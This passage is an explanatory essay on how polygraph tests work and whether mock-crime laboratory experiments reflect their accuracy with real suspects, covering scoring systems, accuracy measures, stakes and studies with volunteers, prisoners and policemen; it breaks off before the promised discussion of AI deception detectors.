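# Do mock-crime experiments show how well polygraphs catch real liars? The dispute and its bearing on AI deception detectors

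## How polygraph tests work and how their accuracy is measured

In a polygraph test, an examiner questions a person while recording their breathing, skin conductance and blood pressure, then uses the recordings to judge whether the answers are truthful. Police use the test on criminal suspects, and some government agencies use it on their staff and job applicants. Some of the highest-ranking officials in the US military took polygraph tests during a hunt for leaks at the Pentagon in 2026, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. The Pentagon tested about 50 Joint Staff members, according to Loving (2026) in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*.

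An employee who fails such a test may lose their career, and a criminal suspect may lose their liberty. Yet most of the evidence on the test's accuracy comes from experiments in which volunteers commit a staged offence, called a mock crime, and then lie about it in the hope of a small bonus. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) pooled 138 sets of results, 88 from experiments and 50 from real cases. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether accuracy measured on volunteers holds for people who have much more to lose and may try to beat the test. This is a dispute about external validity, the extent to which a study's result holds for other people, stakes and settings.

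### The comparison question test

A polygraph records only bodily changes. *Effects of Comparison Question Type and Between Test Stimulation* (Honts and Reavy, 2009) describes a typical set-up. Bands around the chest and abdomen track breathing, electrodes on the palm measure how well the skin conducts electricity, a cuff on the upper arm tracks relative blood pressure, and a light sensor on the thumb tracks blood flow. The record of all these signals is called the chart.

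Polygraph practitioners claim that the physical reactions the instrument records are stronger when a person lies than at other times, as the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, explains. They do not claim that it measures deception directly. People differ in how strongly they react to anything, and a frightened person reacts to most things, so an examiner needs something to compare a reaction with. The most common format, the comparison question test (CQT, called the control question test in older papers), compares it with the same person's reaction to a different uncomfortable question.

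Honts and Reavy's experiment shows how an examination runs. They recruited 250 people through online advertisements and paid them $15 an hour. Each participant drew a sealed envelope that assigned them to steal or not to steal. The thieves went to a university building, took an envelope from an office door and hid the $20 note inside. The innocent participants went to the same office, but only to deliver something. An examiner who did not know which group each person belonged to then tested them all. Participants in both groups could earn a $20 bonus by passing, but an inconclusive result earned no bonus.

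The examination began with a pre-test interview, which in practice can last from half an hour to two hours or more, according to the National Research Council. The examiner asked about the volunteer's health and sleep, told them they were a suspect in a theft, and asked where they had been for the past two hours. The volunteer then heard a short lecture on how the body responds automatically to stresses such as lying, and took a practice test. They picked a number between 2 and 6, told the examiner what it was, and answered "no" as the examiner went through every number from 1 to 7. The examiner then told every volunteer that the lie had produced a highly distinct reaction. Demonstrations like this are meant to convince people that the machine works.

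The examiner then read all the questions aloud before the test, so none of them came as a surprise. Three were relevant questions about the crime ("Did you steal that missing envelope?"). Three were comparison questions about the volunteer's past, such as whether, before 2008, they had ever lied to someone who trusted them or done anything dishonest or illegal. There were also a few neutral questions, such as whether the volunteer was in Idaho.

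Comparison questions are vague and cover years of a person's life, so almost no one can honestly answer "no". In the older, probable-lie version, the examiner steers the person into saying "no" anyway and lets them believe that the answer reflects on their character. In the directed-lie version, the examiner tells them to lie and explains that the test requires a sample of how they react when lying. Honts and Reavy tested both versions and found no significant difference in accuracy.

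The test assumes that liars and truthful people worry about different questions. A liar should react more to the relevant questions, because those could expose them. A truthful person can honestly deny the theft, so the comparison questions about their past should trouble them more. Honts and colleagues describe the expected result as a full crossover, with guilty and innocent people showing opposite patterns. If an innocent person finds the accusation more alarming than any question about their past, they show the guilty pattern and the test wrongly indicates that they are lying.

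Examiners usually go through the question list three to five times and record a chart each time. Examiners who follow the University of Utah's method discuss the questions again between charts, while those who follow US Department of Defense practice do not. This discussion seems to affect accuracy. In Honts and Reavy's study, 23% of innocent volunteers were judged deceptive when the examiner reviewed the questions between charts, compared with 40% when the examiner did not. The review made no significant difference to the verdicts on guilty volunteers. An accuracy figure obtained with one procedure may therefore not apply to another.

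### From charts to a verdict

Most modern examiners score the charts numerically to reach a verdict. *The Utah Numerical Scoring System* (Bell, Raskin and colleagues, 1999) describes one widely studied method. The scorer compares the reaction to each relevant question with the reaction to a comparison question next to it, separately for breathing, skin conductance, blood pressure and finger blood flow. Each comparison gets a score from −3 to +3, which is negative if the relevant question drew the stronger reaction, positive if the comparison question did, and zero if the reactions differ little. The rule for skin conductance is nearly mechanical. A reaction twice as large as the other scores 1, three times as large scores 2, and four times as large scores 3, provided that the recording is stable and the reaction is the largest on the chart.

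The scorer then adds up the 36 scores, which come from three relevant questions on three charts with four kinds of reaction. A total of −6 or lower is judged deceptive, +6 or higher is judged truthful, and anything between is inconclusive. The cut-offs are small compared with the theoretical maximum of 108 in either direction, but most individual scores are zero. In a sample of 50 examinations that Bell and colleagues checked, more than 70% of the scores for breathing and for finger blood flow were zeros, as were about half of those for skin conductance and blood pressure.

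Honts and Reavy scored their charts by computer and applied the same cut-offs of plus and minus 6. Thieves averaged about −23 and innocent volunteers about +16, but individual totals varied so much that the two groups overlapped. Of the 125 thieves, 110 were classified as deceptive and 14 as truthful, and 1 result was inconclusive. Of the 125 innocent volunteers, 84 were classified as truthful and 39 as deceptive, and 2 results were inconclusive.

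Physiology does not determine the cut-off of 6. The National Research Council stresses that such thresholds are policy choices, since a stricter one catches more liars but also accuses more truthful people. Examiners who believe they share a threshold may also be using different ones. In a mock-crime experiment that Szucko and Kleinmuntz published in 1981, six experienced interpreters read the charts of the same 30 people and rated their confidence in each person's guilt on an eight-step scale. If the same step had been the cut-off for every interpreter, the most cautious would have accused 27% of the innocent people and the most suspicious 76%.

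### The concealed information test

Another format, the concealed information test (CIT), also called the guilty knowledge test, checks whether a person recognises details that only someone involved in the crime would know, without asking whether they are guilty. Suppose a burglar got into a house through the bathroom window and the police have kept this secret. The examiner asks whether the burglar got in through the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. An innocent suspect has no reason to react to one option more than another, while the burglar should react most to the bathroom window.

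Someone who doesn't know the right answer to a question with five options will still react most strongly to it one time in five by chance. Examiners therefore ask several questions. With three such questions, the chance that an innocent person reacts most strongly to the right answer every time falls to 1 in 125, as long as the wrong answers are as plausible as the right one.

Suitable questions are hard to find because the test needs a known event with several details that investigators have kept from the public and that the culprit noticed and remembers. Japan is the only country where police use it widely, and Honts and colleagues estimate that even there police used it in only about 0.6% of the criminal acts they investigated in 2018. The argument over real suspects is mostly about the CQT.

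### Specific incidents and screening

Polygraph tests in investigations of specific incidents differ from screening tests in what an examiner can ask and in what would count as a right answer. When police investigate a specific incident, the examiner can ask about it directly, as in "Did you plant the bomb?", and the suspect knows whether a denial is true. Screening starts without any known offence, so the questions have to be generic, such as whether an employee has ever given classified information to an unauthorised person. A loyal employee may not be sure how to answer. The National Research Council gives the example of someone who once carried a classified report outside a secured area for a minute without wrapping it properly. That was a security violation, but whether answering "no" is a lie depends on how the employee understands the question.

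The US Department of Energy's screening programme shows how much this ambiguity can affect accuracy figures. Among the first 2,000 people tested, 85 reacted in a way that suggested deception, and all 85 were cleared after admitting minor infractions. If the programme was looking for spies, those were 85 false alarms, assuming nobody was hiding anything worse. Some officials counted them as 85 successes because each person had something to admit. But the committee had heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor infraction. If minor infractions count, many of the employees who passed should also be counted as liars the test missed, though nobody questioned them in the same way to find out.

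Screening job applicants requires a further inference, because the employer wants to know what applicants will do but can ask only about what they have done. Some cases fall between screening and a criminal investigation. A leak inquiry that tests dozens of officials, for example, concerns a particular event, but most of the people questioned are presumably innocent. Almost all research on accuracy concerns specific incidents, and Bell and colleagues warn that their scoring system has not been validated for screening.

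### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of liars who get a deceptive verdict, and specificity is the share of truthful people who get a truthful one. In Honts and Reavy's experiment, counting everyone tested, sensitivity was 88% and specificity 67%. Both numbers are needed because an examiner could reach 100% sensitivity by giving everyone a deceptive verdict.

Changing the threshold to catch more liars also means wrongly accusing more truthful people, so the National Research Council preferred a measure that covers all thresholds. A curve plots the share of liars caught against the share of truthful people wrongly accused at each threshold, from the most lenient to the harshest. The area under this curve is the accuracy index, A, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1.0 for a perfect test. A is also the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a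 randomly chosen truthful person.

A is easy to misread as the percentage of correct verdicts. With an A of 0.9 and a threshold that gives liars and truthful people the same error rate, the test classifies about 82% of people correctly under the committee's standard assumptions. With an A of 0.8, the figure is 72.5%. An examiner using the second test could catch 88% of liars by lowering the threshold for calling someone deceptive, but would then accuse half of the truthful people.

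Honts and colleagues instead use the detection efficiency coefficient, which is calculated directly from the three verdicts. It is the correlation between a person's actual status (−1 for guilty, +1 for innocent) and the verdict (−1 for deceptive, 0 for inconclusive, +1 for truthful). A coefficient of 0 means there is no relationship between the two, and 1 means every verdict was correct. An inconclusive result lowers the coefficient, but less than an error does.

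The choice of measure matters. Suppose 50 liars and 50 truthful people take a test, and two examiners score the same charts. One uses ordinary cut-offs, while the other gives a definite verdict only when the chart is very clear.

| | Deceptive | Inconclusive | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cut-offs: 50 liars | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Ordinary cut-offs: 50 truthful people | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Cautious cut-offs: 50 liars | 30 | 18 | 2 |
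| Cautious cut-offs: 50 truthful people | 4 | 26 | 20 |

With ordinary cut-offs, 70 of the 100 people get the right verdict. Many researchers leave out inconclusive results, and without the 15 here, accuracy is 70 out of 85, or 82%. The cautious examiner is right about only 50 of the 100 people, but leaving out the 44 inconclusive results makes that 50 out of 56, or 89%. So for the same people and charts, the cautious examiner scores lower than the ordinary one when inconclusive results are counted and higher when they are left out.

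| Measure | Ordinary cut-offs | Cautious cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, counting all 50 liars | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity, counting all 50 truthful people | 60% | 40% |
| Correct, counting everyone | 70% | 50% |
| Correct, dropping inconclusive results | 82% | 89% |
| Accuracy index, inconclusive as a middle category | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Detection efficiency coefficient | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The accuracy index stays the same because it measures how well the charts separate the two groups. The calculation pairs every liar with every truthful person, which makes 2,500 pairs. Under the ordinary cut-offs, the liar has the more deceptive verdict in 1,750 of them and the two tie in 600. Counting each tie as half gives 2,050 out of 2,500, or 0.82. The index stays the same only if inconclusive results are included as a middle category. Without them, the cautious examiner's index would rise to 0.89.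 The detection efficiency coefficient is also the same for both examiners here, but it can differ in other cases. If the 15 inconclusive results under the ordinary cut-offs had all been errors, it would have dropped from 0.60 to 0.41.

The National Research Council found that the share of tests without a verdict ranged from 0 to 50% across nine sets of screening results from the US Department of Defense Polygraph Institute. Excluding inconclusive results can change the reported accuracy considerably. In a 1988 experiment by Kircher and Raskin with 50 guilty and 50 innocent volunteers, listed by Bell and colleagues, it raises the share of correct verdicts from 87% to about 94%. In a smaller 1997 experiment by Horowitz and colleagues, it raises the share for guilty volunteers from 53% to 73%. A claim that the polygraph is "90% accurate" therefore means little unless we know how inconclusive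 results were counted.

Another weakness of the percentage of correct verdicts is that it depends on the base rate, the share of people tested who are lying. If one employee in a thousand is a spy, an examiner who passes everyone without testing them will be right 99.9% of the time. Sensitivity, specificity and A do not change merely because liars are rarer.

### Knowing who lied

Each of these measures requires knowing the ground truth, meaning what actually happened, independently of the test. In a mock crime, the experimenters know it because they randomly assign who steals the envelope and record the assignment. They can keep this from the examiner until the scoring is over. Random assignment also means that thieves and innocent volunteers do not differ systematically in temperament or background, so a difference between their charts must come from the theft and the lying.

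In a field study, which examines tests given to real suspects or employees, researchers seldom know for certain who lied, since the police would have little need of a polygraph if they already knew who committed the crime. Researchers mostly rely on confessions, and sometimes on panels of legal experts who read the case file and make what Honts and Reavy call an educated guess. Honts and Reavy report that confessions follow in between 30% and 80% of police cases that involve a polygraph. Nobody knows how those cases compare with the rest.

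A confession is also weak evidence that the chart was accurate, because people confess even when the machine does not work. The National Research Council describes an experiment with students who had received advance information about a classroom test. Of those connected to a fake lie detector, 13 out of 20 admitted it, compared with 1 out of 20 who were simply asked. Some confessions are also false. In another experiment, researchers showed people a fake chart with a strong reaction to a question about a minor theft they had not committed, and 17% then confessed to it.

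Laboratory researchers avoid these problems because they arrange the lie themselves. They ask volunteers to lie, give them permission and pay them for it, and the worst that can happen to a volunteer who fails the test is losing a bonus. The National Research Council points out that the consequences of failing a test in such experiments almost never match those outside the laboratory. Researchers disagree even on whether higher stakes would make a lie easier or harder to detect.

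## Why higher stakes might make lies easier or harder to detect

Both sides of the disagreement about higher stakes have some support in theory.

### Fear of being caught and fear of a false accusation

The comparison question test (CQT) assumes that people react most to the questions that worry them most. If so, a thief facing prison should react more to "Did you steal the money?" than a volunteer who could lose a $20 bonus. Truthful suspects should also be easier to identify, because they would worry more about their dishonest answers to the comparison questions. Mock-crime experiments would then underestimate how well the test works on real suspects.

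The National Research Council also offers a plausible opposing hypothesis. Truthful suspects may fear a false accusation so much that they react to the relevant questions as liars do. More of them would then fail the test, and experiments with volunteers would overestimate accuracy.

Higher stakes affect the verdict only if they change how strongly a person reacts to relevant questions compared with comparison questions. The Utah system scores skin conductance by the ratio between the two reactions, so if higher stakes doubled every reaction, no score would change. The invented figures below, scored by the same rule, show what could happen if higher stakes raised only the reaction to the relevant question.

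| | Relevant question | Comparison question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar, low stakes | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Liar, high stakes | 8 | 2 | −3 |
| Truthful person, low stakes | 2 | 4 | +1 |
| Truthful person, high stakes | 8 | 4 | −1 |

Both hypotheses can be true at once, because higher stakes can make liars easier to catch while also making truthful people look deceptive. If higher stakes moved everyone's total score towards deception by the same amount, sensitivity would rise and specificity would fall. The accuracy index would stay the same, and an examiner could undo the shift by moving the cut-off. The index would rise only if higher stakes widened the gap between liars' scores and truthful people's scores.

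The psychiatrist Martin Orne, who ran laboratory experiments on lie detection, argued in *Implications of laboratory research for the detection of deception* (1972) that no experiment is likely to make people want to deceive an examiner as much as real suspects do. He therefore expected detection rates to be higher in real cases than in the laboratory, provided that the examiner was competent and the conditions were right.

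Orne applied the same reasoning to tests that defence lawyers arrange for their own clients. A guilty client knows that the lawyer will keep a failed result secret, so the client has less to fear and should find it easier to pass. William Iacono, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota and a prominent critic of the CQT, also expects such "friendly" tests to miss more liars than police tests do, because the fear of detection is lower (Iacono 2001, *Forensic "Lie Detection"*). The two sides therefore disagree less about how fear affects guilty suspects than about how it affects innocent ones.

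### Recognition without fear

The concealed information test (CIT) is based instead on the orienting response, in which people automatically turn their attention to anything new or significant, such as their own name in someone else's conversation, and their bodies react. According to orienting theory, a burglar reacts to the words "bathroom window" because they recognise the detail, whether or not they are afraid.

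If orienting theory is right, stakes may matter less. They could still have some effect, because a detail that could send someone to prison is more significant than one that could cost them a bonus. The National Research Council notes that the test might therefore work better on real suspects, but that the theory is also compatible with other outcomes. Higher stakes should at least do little harm to innocent suspects, because they don't know which answer is the right one.

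An experiment published by Kugelmass, Lieblich and Bergman in 1967 shows that a strong reaction does not require a lie. As Orne describes it, each volunteer took a numbered card and had to answer "yes" every time they were asked whether they had taken a particular number, so they lied about every card except their own. Their own card still tended to produce the larger reaction, often enough to identify it far more reliably than chance.

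Recognition would explain this result, but Orne thought the important factor was the intention to deceive. In a card test that he and Gustafson ran in 1963, detection was hardly better than chance unless volunteers had been told that only intelligent and mature people could fool the machine. Volunteers presumably recognised their cards with or without that message, so recognition alone was not enough to make them detectable. A defender of orienting theory could reply that the message made the card more significant. Both theories fit both experiments, which helps explain why the National Research Council found that theory gave no clear guidance on whether laboratory studies underestimate or overestimate accuracy.

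### Whether a mock crime is only a game

David Lykken, the psychologist who introduced the guilty knowledge test in 1959, was the CQT's best-known critic. Iacono (2024), in *Psychology and the lie detector industry*, credits a 1974 paper by Lykken with drawing academic psychologists' attention to police lie detection. Lykken objected that a mock crime is more like a game than a crime. Volunteers who take the money are following instructions, so they have little to feel guilty about or fear.

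A thief who feels no fear should be hard to catch, so this objection alone might suggest that the test does better outside the laboratory. But the critics worry mainly about innocent volunteers. Iacono, who has written several papers with Lykken, argues that an accusation of stealing an experimenter's money means little to someone who didn't do it. The comparison questions are more disturbing because they pry into the volunteer's real life, so the volunteer reacts more strongly to them and passes. An innocent suspect in a real case is likely to realise that the questions about the crime are the ones that matter. Iacono adds that people who truthfully deny an accusation often react much as they would if they were lying.

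This may exaggerate how easily innocent volunteers pass. Nearly a third of those in Honts and Reavy's experiment failed, although they had only a bonus at stake. But if Iacono is right, innocent suspects in real cases would fail even more often.

Replies came from researchers close to David Raskin, the psychologist whose group developed the Utah scoring system. One was Gordon Barland, who took his doctorate at the University of Utah and published with Raskin. In 1982 he reviewed Lykken's 1981 book *A Tremor in the Blood* for the journal of the American Polygraph Association, a professional body of examiners. Lykken had written that the CQT assumes all guilty people find the relevant questions more threatening than the comparison questions, and all innocent people find them less so. Barland replied that no intelligent examiner believes anything so extreme. He accepted that the test will misjudge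 some people who don't fit the pattern, but said only research can show how many.

That is a fair answer to the charge that the theory is absurd, but it doesn't show how often the test is wrong. Barland also cited mock-crime experiments in which the test had identified truthful people accurately. This reply is weaker because the dispute is about whether such results apply to real suspects. Barland himself raised the possibility that truthful victims and witnesses react strongly to questions about a crime because they went through it. A truthful person with a strong emotional connection to the crime could then fail the test for reasons that a staged theft would seldom reproduce.

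Honts and colleagues later complained that critics simply assume that the consequences of failing strongly affect accuracy. They cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond of research on detecting lies without a polygraph, which found that the liar's motivation made no significant difference. That finding makes it reasonable to ask the critics for evidence. But it concerns how people talk and behave when they lie, so it is only indirect evidence about sweating and blood pressure.

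Orne thought that laboratory experiments had an advantage that could make up for volunteers' weak motivation. In a card test, the numbers a volunteer did not pick are almost perfect comparison questions, whereas an examiner in a real case has to devise comparison questions during an interview. A laboratory detection rate could therefore be too low because of weak motivation or too high because of the better comparison questions. Orne called such rates "essentially meaningless" without the details of the procedure.

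One of his own experiments shows how much those details can matter. In 1964 he and Gustafson compared reading out card numbers in random order with reading them in sequence. At first, random order worked far better, partly because some volunteers beat the sequence by faking a reaction to a wrong number. A real examiner would have asked them to explain that reaction. The researchers then told volunteers that some cards were blank and that they had to convince the investigator they had drawn a blank one. With this small change, the sequence worked at least as well as random order.

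Orne concluded that experiments are mainly useful for learning what makes deception easier or harder to detect. An experiment that reproduces the mechanism at work in real cases can show that a change weakens the test, even if it can't show how accurate the test was before the change.

### How medical tests perform in general use

The National Research Council also drew a comparison with medical diagnostic tests that does not depend on any theory of fear. These tests seldom perform as well in general use as they did when researchers first evaluated them. The reasons are fairly well understood, and most have a counterpart in polygraph testing.

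One reason is that first evaluations of medical tests use clear-cut cases. Researchers typically choose people who clearly do or don't have the disease, and who have no other conditions that could confuse the result. Doctors then use the test on patients with earlier or milder disease, several illnesses at once, or medicines that interfere with it. In a typical mock crime, a volunteer likewise either took the money or did not, and takes the polygraph test soon afterwards. Real suspects may include someone who watched the crime or did only part of what the police suspect.

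Real suspects may also take the test long after the event, when memories and feelings have faded. Iacono argues that this delay helps the guilty. Reactions to emotional material weaken with repetition (habituation), so a suspect who has denied the same accusation many times may no longer react to it much, whereas the comparison questions are new.

Another reason is that the people running the tests in studies are often experts. Specialist technicians usually run the first evaluations of a medical test, often in the laboratories that helped to develop it, while ordinary clinics handle and interpret samples less consistently. Polygraph studies also usually have much better equipment and better-trained examiners than is normal in the field. Skill matters a great deal in the CQT because the result depends heavily on the comparison questions the examiner devises. Orne believed the test could be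 very powerful in the right hands, but said it was unclear how often the average examiner met that standard.

Verification bias arises when a test's result affects whether, or how thoroughly, anyone checks the true condition. If doctors biopsy only patients whose scans look suspicious, they will confirm many of the tumours that scans found but seldom learn about the tumours that scans missed. The scans will therefore seem more sensitive than they are.

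Orne described the same problem in police work. When a suspect passes, detectives usually look elsewhere, so if that suspect was guilty, they may never find out. When a suspect fails, detectives may look harder for evidence, which can make even an innocent person more likely to be found guilty. Either way, what happens later in the case tends to agree with the test.

Field studies are the obvious place to check whether laboratory results carry over, but they are subject to verification bias, which mock crimes avoid. If a field study reports the same accuracy as an experiment, both figures may be too high, the experiment's because its cases were too easy and the field study's because nobody discovered some of the errors.

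An examiner's expectations can have a similar effect. Orne compared the examiner with a doctor who knows a patient's history before reading an X-ray and may see what the history suggests. He argued that the polygraph is more vulnerable because an examiner's suspicions may change how they conduct the interview, and therefore how the suspect reacts, while an X-ray technician's suspicions cannot change the film.

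For these reasons the National Research Council judged that research most likely overstates the accuracy of polygraph tests in real criminal cases. Accuracy could fall further between the laboratory and real use than it does in medicine because, unlike a disease, a guilty suspect tries to pass the test and has more reason to learn how when the consequences are serious. Iacono points out that a guilty volunteer has little to lose by failing and so little incentive to prepare.

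The analogy with medicine also leaves out the possibility that fear makes lies easier to detect by strengthening a liar's reactions. A tumour doesn't become easier to see when the diagnosis matters more. Medical experience therefore can't rule out that laboratory studies underestimate the polygraph's accuracy in real cases. It does suggest that fear would have to help enough to outweigh the effects of less clear-cut cases and less skilled examiners outside the laboratory.

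### Evidence that would separate the hypotheses

To separate the hypotheses, researchers would have to vary what people stand to lose, know for certain who lied, and report results for liars and truthful people separately. If fear of detection matters most, more liars should fail as the stakes rise, while truthful people should pass at least as often. If fear of a false accusation matters more, the clearest sign would be more failures among truthful people. More failures in both groups could reflect a shift in everyone's scores, so researchers would also need to check whether the accuracy index had changed. In a CIT, higher stakes should barely change innocent people's results.

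Such an experiment is hard to run because innocent volunteers would have to believe that failing could seriously harm them. Among the laboratory studies of specific incidents that the National Research Council reviewed, only one, by Ginton and colleagues in 1982, involved consequences that mattered outside the polygraph room, and it was too small to give a useful estimate of accuracy. Comparing existing studies can't replace such an experiment, because Honts and colleagues found that the strength of people's motivation was almost inseparable from whether a study took place in the laboratory or the field.

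Tests arranged by defence lawyers offer another possible comparison, because the suspects are real but failing has few consequences. If fear of detection helps polygraphs catch liars, guilty clients should pass these tests more often than guilty suspects pass police tests. In 2001 Iacono reported that nobody had studied the accuracy of such tests. Such a study would need a way to establish which clients were guilty without relying on the polygraph.

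## Mock-crime experiments in the laboratory

Mock-crime experiments vary widely in how closely they resemble a real case. The examiner may test a student who has little to gain by passing, or a prisoner who could win a month's wages. Researchers have compared such experiments to see whether accuracy changes with realism.

### One experiment from start to finish

Honts and Reavy adapted a procedure that Raskin's group at the University of Utah developed in the 1970s. Their report reprints the scripts, which show what the guilty and innocent volunteers were asked to do.

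The advertisement offered temporary work as a participant in polygraph research. Honts and Reavy turned away people with heart problems, people under psychiatric care and anyone who had taken a polygraph test before. The 126 women and 124 men who took part were aged 18 to 65, a more varied group than the college students used in most such experiments.

Both groups of volunteers received their instructions by video, introduced with the words "Your mission, if you choose to accept it". Thieves had 30 minutes to steal the $20 and get rid of the envelope without leaving fingerprints. They needed an excuse ready in case anyone stopped them, and the video gave them a phone number to call if they were caught. They also had to return the money after the test. These instructions fit Lykken's complaint that a mock crime is like a game.

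The thieves claimed they had gone to the building to deliver an envelope, which the innocent volunteers really had done, so the examiners heard much the same story from everyone. Honts, who had 32 years' experience, tested some of the volunteers himself and trained a research assistant and two undergraduates to test the rest. Another experienced examiner, who did not know who was guilty, edited the recordings before a computer scored them.

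The novices' results did not differ significantly from Honts's. That is surprising if skill matters as much as Orne believed, although all four followed the same procedure and none scored the charts.

Of the 247 volunteers who received a definite verdict, 194 (79%) received the right one. Honts and Reavy had also compiled 12 laboratory experiments that they considered high quality, and accuracy in those averaged about 91%, again counting only definite verdicts. Their own experiment was more than twice as large as any of the 12. Some of their volunteers did not have the questions reviewed between charts, but this explains little of the gap, since accuracy was still only 81% among those who had the review.

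In the published version of the experiment, *The comparison question polygraph test* (2015), an experienced examiner also scored the charts without knowing who was guilty. Guilt accounted for about 37% of the variation in the computer's scores and 29% of the variation in the examiner's.

The experiment was designed mainly to compare probable-lie with directed-lie questions, and random assignment suits that comparison well. Thieves averaged about −26 with probable-lie questions and −21 with directed-lie questions, while innocent volunteers averaged +15 and +17. Honts and Reavy recommend the directed-lie version because examiners can read it from a script and don't have to manoeuvre anyone into lying. The experiment can't show whether an innocent suspect facing prison would still worry about a lie the examiner told them to tell.

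After the test, 97 of the 125 thieves said they had tried to influence the result. These improvised attempts had no significant effect on the scores.

### The 1988 meta-analysis

In 1983 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed 14 mock-crime experiments. The share of correct verdicts ranged from 71% to 100% for guilty volunteers and from 49% to 97% for innocent ones. Overall, 61% of verdicts were correct in the experiments, compared with 82% in studies of real suspects. If both figures were right, the experiments underestimated the test's accuracy with real suspects.

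Kircher, Horowitz and Raskin (1988), in *Meta-analysis of Mock Crime Studies of the Control Question Polygraph Technique*, examined whether the least realistic experiments had produced the worst results. They analysed 14 experiments and calculated a detection efficiency coefficient for each. Chance differences between small samples could explain only about 24% of the variation, so they looked for other causes. They gave each experiment a 0 or a 1 on three features:

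| Feature | Scored 1 if | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | The volunteers were not students | 0.61 |
| Incentives | Guilty and innocent volunteers had equal and stronger incentives to pass | 0.73 |
| Decision policy | Examiners used standard field methods of scoring | 0.67 |

Together, the three features accounted for up to 65% of the variation in accuracy. Taken at face value, this supports the idea that the test works better when people have more at stake.

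The effects of the three features are hard to separate because the features tended to occur together. Five experiments had all three and four had none. All six experiments with non-student volunteers also scored 1 for incentives, so they can't show how prisoners or policemen would have done without incentives. The correlations that Kircher and colleagues published among the features imply weights in their combined analysis of 0.67 for incentives, 0.44 for decision policy and −0.22 for non-student subjects. Using non-students goes with higher accuracy on its own, but with slightly lower accuracy once the other two features are taken into account. With only 14 experiments, none of these weights is reliable. Three sets of random numbers would explain about 23% of the variation on average.

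Raskin was an author of four of the five experiments that had all three features, so his group's methods or skill may also partly explain the experiments' high accuracy.

The score for incentives is also a poor measure of what people stood to lose. Eight of the nine experiments that scored 1 offered cash bonuses of $5 to $20, and the ninth threatened people's careers. A $5 bonus counted as strong because both guilty and innocent participants could earn it. An experiment that offered guilty students $10 and threatened innocent ones with the loss of course credit scored 0. Another experiment, in which Bradley and Janisse threatened students with a painful electric shock if they failed, also scored 0.

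Bradley and Janisse's experiment, published in 1981, directly compared students who were threatened with students who were not. The threat made no difference to accuracy. Some students may not have believed that a university would carry it out, but the result does not support the pattern that Kircher and colleagues found across experiments.

Kircher and colleagues warned that their results did not show cause and effect, and that small differences in how they scored the features could have changed the correlations a great deal. They suggested that losing $20 might mean little to a student but a lot to someone unemployed or in prison.

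### Experiments with prisoners

Raskin had already run a mock-crime experiment in a prison in British Columbia. He reported the results in *Psychopathy and Detection of Deception in a Prison Population* (1975) and published them with the psychologist Robert Hare in 1978. The inmates earned 75 cents a day, so the $20 prize was worth almost 27 days' pay.

A coin toss decided which of the 48 inmates would be guilty. Guilty inmates had to take a $20 note from a drawer in a room that was normally off limits, while a guard stood at the door. Everyone then denied the theft in a CQT, and anyone who passed won $20. The examiner did not know who was guilty.

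| | Deceptive | Inconclusive | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 guilty inmates | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| 24 innocent inmates | 2 | 1 | 21 |

Classing some results as inconclusive did not hide many errors in this experiment. When Raskin recalculated the verdicts so that only a score of zero was inconclusive, 96% of the guilty inmates and 88% of the innocent ones were still classified correctly.

Lykken objected that the inmates could win money but faced no realistic threat, and that the examiner who had interviewed them also scored their charts. Christopher Patrick designed a new experiment to address both objections. *The validity of lie detection with criminal psychopaths* describes how he tested 48 inmates, half of them guilty, about a mock theft. Professional examiners ran the tests, and blind scorers, who did not know which inmates were guilty, worked from the charts. Patrick also introduced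 a "group contingency threat". In a group contingency, the consequences for the whole group depend on how its members perform, so an inmate who fails may have to answer to the others.

Excluding inconclusive results, the test correctly classified 87% of the guilty inmates but only 56% of the innocent ones. Honts and Reavy list 92% and 64% for the version that Patrick and Iacono published in 1989. On either set of figures, more than a third of the innocent inmates with a definite verdict failed. In Raskin's experiment, the corresponding figures for correct classification were 100% of the guilty and 91% of the innocent.

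We would expect this pattern if fear of a false accusation makes truthful people look deceptive. Fear of detection should have made the guilty easier to catch, but Raskin's test had already caught almost all of them. Patrick's experiment does not settle the matter, because it differed from Raskin's in more than the threat. Different examiners ran the tests, and the blind scorers had not met the inmates.

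Half of the inmates in each experiment were psychopaths, and the guilty psychopaths were as easy to detect as the other guilty inmates. Raskin notes that psychopaths tend to have weak bodily reactions, and many people believed they could beat the polygraph. If the CQT depends on fear, psychopaths should be harder to catch. The result therefore counts somewhat against the fear theory, unless the prospect of winning or losing $20 aroused something other than fear.

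### Policemen who had really cheated

An Israeli experiment came closer to a real investigation because the participants did not know they were in an experiment. Ginton, Daie and colleagues (1982), in *A method for evaluating the use of the polygraph*, studied policemen on a training course. According to Kircher and colleagues, 21 policemen took a required aptitude test and then marked their own papers, which gave them a chance to change their answers. The researchers had chemically treated the answer sheets so they could tell who had cheated. They later told the policemen they were suspected of cheating, asked them to take a polygraph test, and led them to believe their careers might depend on the result.

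Seven of the policemen had cheated, but only two of those seven took the test. The other five refused or confessed first. Of the 14 who had not cheated, 13 took it. With two liars, sensitivity can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the experiment provides almost no evidence of how well the test catches people who lie when their career is at stake.

The results for all 15 policemen still help show what examiners rely on. One examiner saw only the charts, another only watched how the policemen behaved, and a third did both. The third was the most accurate, and the charts alone were no better than behaviour alone. Bradley, Cullen and Carle (1996) report in *Control Question Tests by Police and Laboratory Polygraph Operators* that the original examiners were right in 92% to 93% of the cases they decided, while blind scoring of the charts was right in about 60%. Each person makes up almost 7% of a sample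 of 15, so these figures are very uncertain. But they suggest that some of the accuracy credited to the polygraph may come from watching the suspect.

Few researchers are likely to repeat this design. Kircher and colleagues thought that entrapping people and deceiving them about an experiment might breach research ethics.

### Real secrets and a staged shooting

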